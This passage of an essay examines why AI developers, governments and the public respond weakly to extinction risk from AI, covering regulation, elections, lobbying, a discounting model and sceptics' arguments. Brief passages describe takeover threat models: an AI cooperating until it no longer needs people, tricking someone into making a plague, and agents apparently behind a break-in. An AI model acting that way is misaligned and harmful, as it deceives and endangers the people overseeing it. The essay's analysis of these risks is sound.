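With so few cases, any pattern is tentative. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at about 70%, which is higher than Christiano's estimate, but the two also disagree about whether people inside a company can change what it does. Researchers who stay because they believe they can help may be right, but that is also the most comfortable thing for them to believe. Leike's move to a rival company suggests that some people who leave distrust a particular company, not AI development as a whole. It also means that a resignation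 over safety can strengthen a competitor.

### When the reasons would be sound

The benefits of AI are a strong reason to build it at some point, but a weak reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that finished AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million avoidable deaths, or 0.75% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who put that risk at 15%, that is a twentieth of the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. On the developers' own estimates, then, a delay would be worthwhile unless it let somebody worse build AI first.

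The need to study dangerous systems was a better reason to build them in 2023 than it is now. Amodei himself calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers don't need stronger ones yet. The argument would be sound for a company that studied the models it had, moved people and computing power to that work, and built the next model only when the results allowed. Anthropic's transfer of engineers is a step in that direction. The argument becomes an excuse when a company learns that its models misbehave and still trains a stronger one on schedule.

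The race argument is the main justification, and it is sound only if the company is safer than the rivals it fears, those rivals are likely to continue without it, and the company would want a general halt if it could get one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz presses Amodei on this last condition. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The race is Amodei's reason for building only if he would. Otherwise, he is building because he thinks AI is worth the risk, and he should defend that judgement without mentioning China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats feasibility as an open question that political will could change, and finds many precedents for effort on the necessary scale.

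Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, and a company with $81.3 billion from new investors has strong motives not to. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it, would also make the discovery less likely. The promise would be more credible if Anthropic named the test results that would make it stop and let outsiders see its results. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators now inside the companies haven't received the full access the companies promised.

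Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Anthropic will soon face that judgement. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January, but outsiders won't know what would satisfy him.

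## Why governments have moved slowly

AI companies that can't trust one another to slow down would need less trust if a government set the same limit for all of them and punished any that broke it. No government has set such a limit, though several have begun to regulate the most capable models.

### What governments have done

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later, and it can also order a model off the European market. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among those risks. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, which cover sensitive uses of AI such as hiring, until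 December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, the states acted first. California's law on the largest AI developers took effect in January 2026. It requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also adopted a safety law. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure, so a company that reports a danger honestly can usually continue developing its AI.

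President Trump has opposed these state laws. In December 2025 he signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked his AI adviser, David Sacks, to draft a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Congress has not passed such a law. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) uses an accurate term for the arrangement, since nobody can enforce the accord in court.

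A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. In November Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced on 20 November that the two countries would set "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what these would be or when they would apply.

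Governments have acted slowly on disclosure and almost not at all on development itself. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. That is an ordinary pace for a large European law, but it is too slow if Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. None of the measures limits how capable a model may become or sets what a company must prove before it trains a more powerful one.

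### Whether AI moved votes in November

Politicians have little reason to hurry over a danger that loses them few votes. A week after the midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Both results can be right, because a voter can call several things a major factor but has only one main reason.

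The clearest evidence that voters will act on AI comes from local ballot measures on data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 measures in ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed the facilities and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

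It is harder to show that AI decided any seat in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, and congressional Republicans on average lean towards supporting data centers. Voters' anger about the cost of living and the war in Iran also hurt the party, and a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

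CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still mainly voted Republican. AI may have helped Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who made data centers central to their campaigns, but it didn't lead many people to vote against their party.

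There is even less sign that fear of extinction moved votes. In the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were not angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Several politicians responded to that feeling, and to the ballot results, by turning against data centers. That wouldn't slow superintelligence much if companies built the same computers elsewhere, and The Free Press Journal reports that some analysts think projects might move to other states.

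The midterm elections may still change what the government does, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will enter the House. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas and that Representative Greg Casar wants the House to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". But a new law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature.

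### Industry lobbying

Many campaigners blame the companies' money. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, some of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It favours light federal rules that would override state laws. Its best-known success came in June 2026, when Alex Bores, the architect of New York's law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after it spent $8 million against him. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, says the committees wanted to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out on AI safety", as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports.

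Bores's defeat is weaker evidence than it looks. Public First, which supports stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent $15 million on his side, nearly twice as much as its rival Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. AI money therefore funded both sides, although both groups promote AI.

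The industry's money also won few close races. Leading the Future could claim that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, but many of them had safe seats. White (2026) calculates in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and crypto committees lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. Winning candidates did not always do what the donors wanted, either. Byron Donalds won the race for governor of Florida with more than $2 million of advertising from Leading the Future, but came out in favour of state rules that its funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

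Lobbyists can still slow a government down without winning elections. NDTV Profit points out that a federal bill has to get past the House, the Senate and the president, and an opponent needs to stop it at only one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point when he reminded reporters of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and would have held them responsible for serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later dropped both requirements. Newsom said he vetoed the first bill because it singled out large models without considering how people used them, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. Still, the final law was much closer to what the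 companies would accept. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, sums up the industry's attitude to government as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don’t really."

Lobbying explains the weakness of particular laws better than it explains the general lack of action. Companies also lobbied hard in Brussels, and the EU regulated them anyway. In September 2026 OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules, but none followed.

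### The fear of losing to China

Trump gives several reasons for rejecting restraint. The first is that he doubts the danger. In a call broadcast on stage in September, he told Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 8 November, the columnist Ross Douthat pointed out that some industry leaders see a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. Trump replied that the risk was less real than people say and that the government could manage it, mentioning the Justice Department. He said he had advised the head of one large AI company, whom he didn't name, to prepare for prison.

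His other reasons mostly concern China. He believes that whoever wins the AI race wins overall, and that China will have the technology if the United States does not. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails but did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position". He also argues that critics of AI help China, and that a smart president is all the protection the country needs (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)).

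Officials who want to restrain AI mostly cite harms other than extinction. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, wants to regulate chatbots and set federal technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, has introduced legislation on testing AI for nuclear risks. Ben McAdams, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, wants federal guardrails because AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closest to discussing extinction on election night, when he accused technology leaders of building bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity. These are reasons to do something about AI, but they don't counter the argument that China would keep developing it if the United States held back.

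That argument would deserve an answer even if Trump had never called the danger a hoax. A president who took extinction seriously might still keep going if he thought a rival would build the same thing less carefully, just as companies in a race might. But Trump's premise that China has no guardrails is wrong. Douthat told him that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Since 2023 China has required companies to put public chatbots through security assessments, although these mostly concern political content and social stability.

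If fear of China holds Washington back, Trump should become more willing to accept limits when China accepts them too. The announcement of joint guardrails fits that prediction. He told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", a different tone from September. But his government made no concessions in the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers.

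Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump can risk talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right about Trump, a shrinking American lead would make an agreement harder to reach, as would doubts about whether China was complying.

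Voters seem less worried than Trump about losing the AI race to China. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cites older polls in which Americans preferred a careful approach over racing China, so Trump is probably not just following public opinion.

### What officials say in private

Some officials may fear extinction from AI but keep quiet because they would gain little by speaking first. The main testimony comes from Nate Soares, who has been talking to American politicians since mid-2023 and says they are much more open to the subject than people assume. He adds that the officials who agree with him can't solve the problem unless many more join them, in the United States and abroad.

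The praise for Soares and Yudkowsky's book shows a similar pattern. It came from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and several people who had worked on national security, including Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy, both formerly of the White House National Security Council. Almost all of them had left government. They may feel freer to speak now, though serving officials also rarely endorse books of any kind. One endorser, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought governments should still prepare for the worst. Soares is also an interested party, and the officials who agree to meet him are probably more sympathetic than other officials.

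An anonymous survey would be better evidence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few surveys of American officials. The researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

| What the officials answered | 2022 | 2023 |
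|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation among Republican officials rose by 25 points in a year, so officials can change their minds quickly. But officials worried mostly about things other than extinction: 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Another question found that 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. These answers suggest that many officials may lack the knowledge to form a firm view and may not think the matter is their job, which is a simpler explanation than hidden fear.

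The survey covered local officials in 2023 and included no one who would vote on a national law or negotiate with China. A similar survey of members of Congress, with a question about extinction, could show how many privately agree with Soares. For now, agreement looks less common and less hidden than he suggests. The British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign, for example, have done so publicly.

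### Whether countries wait for others to act

Economists have a standard reason to expect governments to do too little to prevent extinction. If one country makes AI safer, people everywhere benefit, but that country pays the whole cost. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting others do the work. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so Americans would make up only about 4% of the people saved by an expensive American rule.

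Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, but the benefit to them alone is enough to justify action. A rule that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules, which would make this rule worth roughly $4.4 trillion to Americans. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar argument in 2023, concluding that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. A government that accepted the size of the risk should therefore act even if it cared only about its own citizens, and free-riding can't explain why it doesn't.

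The United States also cannot easily free-ride, because most of the leading AI developers are American and no other country can slow them down on its behalf. A country without such developers could join a treaty or press Washington to act without giving up much, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. Free-riding might apply better to countries that have smaller AI industries and hope to catch up while others hold back.

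No study appears to have tested free-riding on AI safety. The nearest evidence is what people say about countries that act alone. Lautier complains that the EU has chosen rules while the US and China race, and that European companies are caught between them. That is a worry about losing business, which also gives governments a reason to wait. But a government that waited only because it feared for its companies would welcome a treaty that bound everybody, while a free-rider would want the treaty but try to stay out of it.

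### Short horizons and the Paradox of Doom

Elections also reward politicians for quick results. American House members face voters every two years, and a disaster that a law prevents doesn't appear on the news. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for federal spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

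This evidence comes from other risks, and it applies less well to AI than to floods. By Hubinger's or Amodei's estimates, a catastrophe could happen during a serving politician's career, perhaps before the next election. Short terms of office also can't explain why China has not halted AI development, since Xi faces no voters.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they will invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. This reason for impatience would apply even to a government that never held an election.

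Their model starts with one selfish person who enjoys some well-being each year for as long as they live. In any year there is a chance *m* that this person dies and a chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. Both stay the same for ever, however old the person gets. The person cares about later years exactly as much as this one, provided they are alive to enjoy them. The chance of being alive after *t* years is (1 − *m*)ᵗ(1 − *M*)ᵗ, so the total expected well-being is

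*U* = Σ (1 − *m*)ᵗ(1 − *M*)ᵗ *u*(*c*ₜ)

where *u*(*c*ₜ) is the well-being that the person gets from what they consume in year *t*. Each later year counts for a little less because the person may not live to see it. To a selfish person, it makes no difference whether *m* or *M* is the cause.

If people care about their descendants as much as themselves, the birth rate *b* also matters. The family grows each year by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*), so the weight on each year becomes (1 − *M*)(1 + *b*)(1 − *m*). When births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to 1 and only 1 − *M* is left, because having children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider people who care about passing on their genes, and people who care about average rather than total well-being. In every version, a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient.

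The effect can be large. If a society discounts the future by 1% a year for reasons other than extinction risk, a benefit that arrives in 30 years has a weight of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the weight to 0.99³⁰ × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.55. A project that costs 60 now and yields 100 in 30 years is worth doing in the first case but not in the second. A yearly risk of 1% is realistic for someone who shares Hubinger's view, since it adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

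So a society that fears extinction should build fewer railways and plant fewer forests. Joel Slemrod found some evidence of this from the Cold War, when countries where more people expected a world war tended to save less. But a safety measure, unlike a railway, is meant to reduce the chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's equations leave out this effect because they treat *M* as fixed.

Letting the measure change *M* is simple. If every year is as good as this one, the sum of the weights on all future years is the number of years like this one that the future is worth today. The table keeps the 1% discount and shows the effect of a measure that permanently cuts the yearly risk by one percentage point.

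| Yearly risk of extinction | Weight of a benefit in 30 years | Value of the future, in years like this one | Gain from cutting the risk by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 100 | – |
| 1% | 0.55 | 50 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 34 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 9 | 0.9 |

The last column partly supports Growiec and Prettner, because the gain shrinks as the danger grows. Someone who expects to die anyway gains less from a small reduction in risk. But even at a 10% yearly risk, a one-point cut is worth nine-tenths of a year of everyone's well-being, far more than a few safety institutes or a six-week delay would cost. Even in this version, the incentive to prevent extinction is strong enough to justify much more than governments are doing.

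The model also assumes that the risk is the same every year, while many people who fear AI think the danger is concentrated in the next decade or two. The benefits of prevention would then come soon, and discounting would hardly reduce them. The model leaves out companies, rivals, elections and the choices governments have to make, such as between a safety law and a hospital. Ordinary impatience may also matter more than fear of extinction. At the 5% discount rate that economists often use in models of whole economies, a benefit 30 years away is worth about 0.21 of its full value, before accounting for the risk of extinction.

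Growiec and Prettner recognise one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can support it and become more patient at the same time. They suggest that people might believe this of a pause in dangerous AI development or of certain kinds of safety research. Witte's research on fear led to a similar condition, that people must believe the recommended action will work.

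The paradox also can't explain what most governments are doing now, because it applies only to governments that believe in the danger. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as though *M* were about zero. Trump says roughly that it is, and a president who thinks the warnings are a hoax has no reason to become impatient because of them.

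## The view that a muted response is reasonable

Every explanation so far assumes that people should be doing more about extinction risk from AI. If the danger is tiny, or nobody can say how large it is, their muted response needs no more explanation than governments' lack of plans for an alien invasion.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety." President Trump's claim that the warnings are a hoax is a weaker case for a muted response, because it would require a great many people to be lying.

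They think policymakers invest far too little in protecting society from AI's other dangers, so they are not defending inaction on AI in general. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, likewise told his readers in September not to worry about extinction by 2030. In October he called for more regulation because reckless AI would cost lives, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Some people do want no restraint at all. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a "tech right", including the investor Marc Andreessen, that thinks regulation would hand the lead to China. The more careful sceptics claim only that society is right not to organise itself around extinction, however badly it is handling AI's other dangers.

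### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority, but they dispute the estimate. They made this argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and republished it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

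A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, as car insurers do. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, and the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are weak evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any yet observed will occur. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that such data eventually override an astronomer's initial beliefs. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable theory or data.

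That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting things like elections) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

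Track records don't show whose estimates of small risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly. The other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%, so she puts a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under a common scoring rule. By a rough calculation, that falls to about a hundred thousand if both forecast the same events, still far more than anyone's record contains. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up.

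Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to a cause. They conclude that a government that restricts what people may build must give them a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

This is a good argument against basing drastic laws on a number, but some people wrongly take it as an argument that the risk is low. *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues for dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence, which in practice means acting as if the risk were zero. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that scattered predictions show "we are clueless" but also that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If nobody knows,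 0.38% deserves no more trust than 10%. Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favour either side should assign doom a higher probability than they might first suppose.

A reader replying to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* raised another problem with citing low forecasts as a reason for calm. Some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI, in which case their optimism is a poor reason for governments to do nothing.

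### Whether AI could kill everyone

Other sceptics examine how extinction would happen. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, identifies three ways one species drives another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. It argues that AI does none of these. People mine its metals, build its power stations and make its chips, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. To do without them it would need a fully automated economy, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. The paper describes steps on the way, such as automated mining or weapons of mass destruction under AI control, as checkpoints at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

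Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how all of humanity would die, even granting that machines might be superintelligent and want to take over. The usual suggestion is an engineered plague. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making one depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

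In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten extinction but "could not rule out the possibility." He objects that nobody ever rules anything out, and that people then mistake a minuscule chance for a serious one.

People who fear extinction often reply that someone playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison is partly fair, but the rules of chess guarantee that one side can win. The same reply could also be made to any objection, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains in the Scripps report that claims nobody can disprove resemble religious ones.

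There is a different reason to doubt the checkpoints. A system that depends on people and can plan ahead has a reason to cooperate until it no longer needs them, so its dependence may only delay the danger. People also have to notice a checkpoint when they reach it. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

Some sceptics have also had to weaken their claims about the limits of AI. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much, and lists the improvements that followed. Pinker can still argue that being good at many tasks doesn't make a system all-powerful, but sceptics who relied on the elementary mistakes AI made in 2023 need a new argument.

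Richards and colleagues also argue that AI researchers' behavior shows they know, "at some level", that extinction is remote, because most would refuse to bomb data centers or accept controls like those on nuclear weapons. This inference would work only if researchers had no other reason to continue their work. They have several, including salaries and competition with rivals, and many employees of AI companies have since asked for the means to slow down.

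### A story that suits the industry

The science writer Philip Ball wonders in Prospect why posts by a 27-year-old researcher caused such a panic when others had said the same for years. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. It presents itself as geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and the public already knows the rest of the story from *Frankenstein* and from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects that news programmes treat the industry's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom as the experts and marginalise critics.

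Marx puts it more bluntly in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, asking why anyone should trust the industry to say where its technology is heading. Hamiel calls the warnings a "human extinction humble brag", and thinks each company has to join in because staying silent would make its models seem weaker. Marcus believes that many of the people who warn are sincere, but that their warnings have the same effect, because investors hear that the technology is enormously powerful and put in billions more.

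If these critics are right that the warnings are a sales campaign, it is sensible to ignore them. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the hype or the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, and the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people. They also note that many who signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, including academics and philanthropists, don't share the executives' interests. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, but anyone can check both points. The companies' investors don't all gain from fear either. Andreessen, who has a great deal of money in AI, has called the fears overblown since 2023.

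### Answers that cost nothing

Majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they fear what AI could do to humanity, and this is the main evidence that the public is failing to act on its beliefs. Sceptics can reply that the public never held those beliefs. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true, and answers to pollsters fit that definition.

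People sometimes use surveys to express a mood. After Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his ceremony and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Some 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one. They could presumably see the difference but wanted to support their side. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers about political facts shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI may destroy humanity may mean that they dislike technology companies. Researchers cannot test this by paying for correct answers, because nobody yet knows whether AI will destroy humanity.

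Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half of one percent of Americans name AI, or advancing technology, as the country's most important problem. They think most of those people have something like a local data center in mind.

The Irish Times asks why anyone who believes the 10% estimate would pay into a pension. But an American man of 55 has roughly a one in ten chance of dying before he is 65, and it isn't considered hypocritical for him to save. Total savings across the economy are a better test of belief. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to bring either extinction or enormous wealth within a few decades, they would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates at the time showed little sign of this, which suggests that people who manage money did not share the fear, though they could be as wrong as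 anyone else.

People are sometimes sincere, however, even when their answers to a poll have no consequences for them. Americans who told pollsters that they opposed data centers in their communities also risked nothing by saying so, and voters then sided with the opponents in nearly every ballot measure on the subject. There has been no ballot measure on superintelligence. Doubts about the sincerity of poll answers also apply only to the public. Evan Hubinger published his estimate under his own name while working for Anthropic, rather than giving it in an anonymous poll.

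### Psychology aimed at those who warn

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, the AI scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asked why well-informed people worry about dangers he considers unrealistic. He thinks some want to attract investors, pose as saviours or get governments to burden their competitors. Others begin with a mild remark, get attention and praise, and become more alarmist. After a few rounds of this, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

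Hamiel adds that people who preach doom live in bubbles and play to their audiences. He also blames films, whose viewers suspend disbelief and don't resume it afterwards. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes a closed community in which the same circles of rationalists (who aim to reason clearly) and effective altruists (who aim to do the most good) supply both the people who build AI and the people who warn about it. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, also from Talking Points Memo, suggests that the habit of swapping extinction odds comes from venture capital, where investors constantly hear wild forecasts. But the article warns that reflexive disbelief is too easy as well.

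Another explanation is religious. The scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on intelligent machines repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares warnings about AI with those of environmentalists who expected technology to bring catastrophe and says that new risks usually turn out to be much like old ones.

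Status may also affect how people judge the risk. Those whose standing rests on their intelligence have the most to lose from a machine that surpasses it, and could mistake a threat to their profession for a danger to everyone. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after he won a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman gave two reasons: he was very worried about extinction, and he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. A sceptic could suspect that the second reason influenced the first, but Tsimerman stated both openly.

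None of these writers offers data on the people who warn about AI. Their evidence comes from studies of other groups, and some of it is weak. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues, is the classic study of believers who hold on to a prophecy. It describes a small group that expected a great flood and supposedly recruited harder when it didn't come. In 2025 Thomas Kelly, working from newly opened archives, concluded that the group had fallen apart and stopped recruiting. The mechanisms these writers propose also fit the sceptics. Marcus has attention, an audience and a long public record to be consistent with, and Ng runs AI businesses and says he is on the side of the AI community.

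### What the two sides disagree about

Each side explains the other's position psychologically, with PauseAI attributing the sceptics' doubts to fear and denial, and Ng and Hamiel attributing the warnings to vanity and fiction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a different picture by examining the arguments themselves. It covers what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises, and a third model combined the results. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

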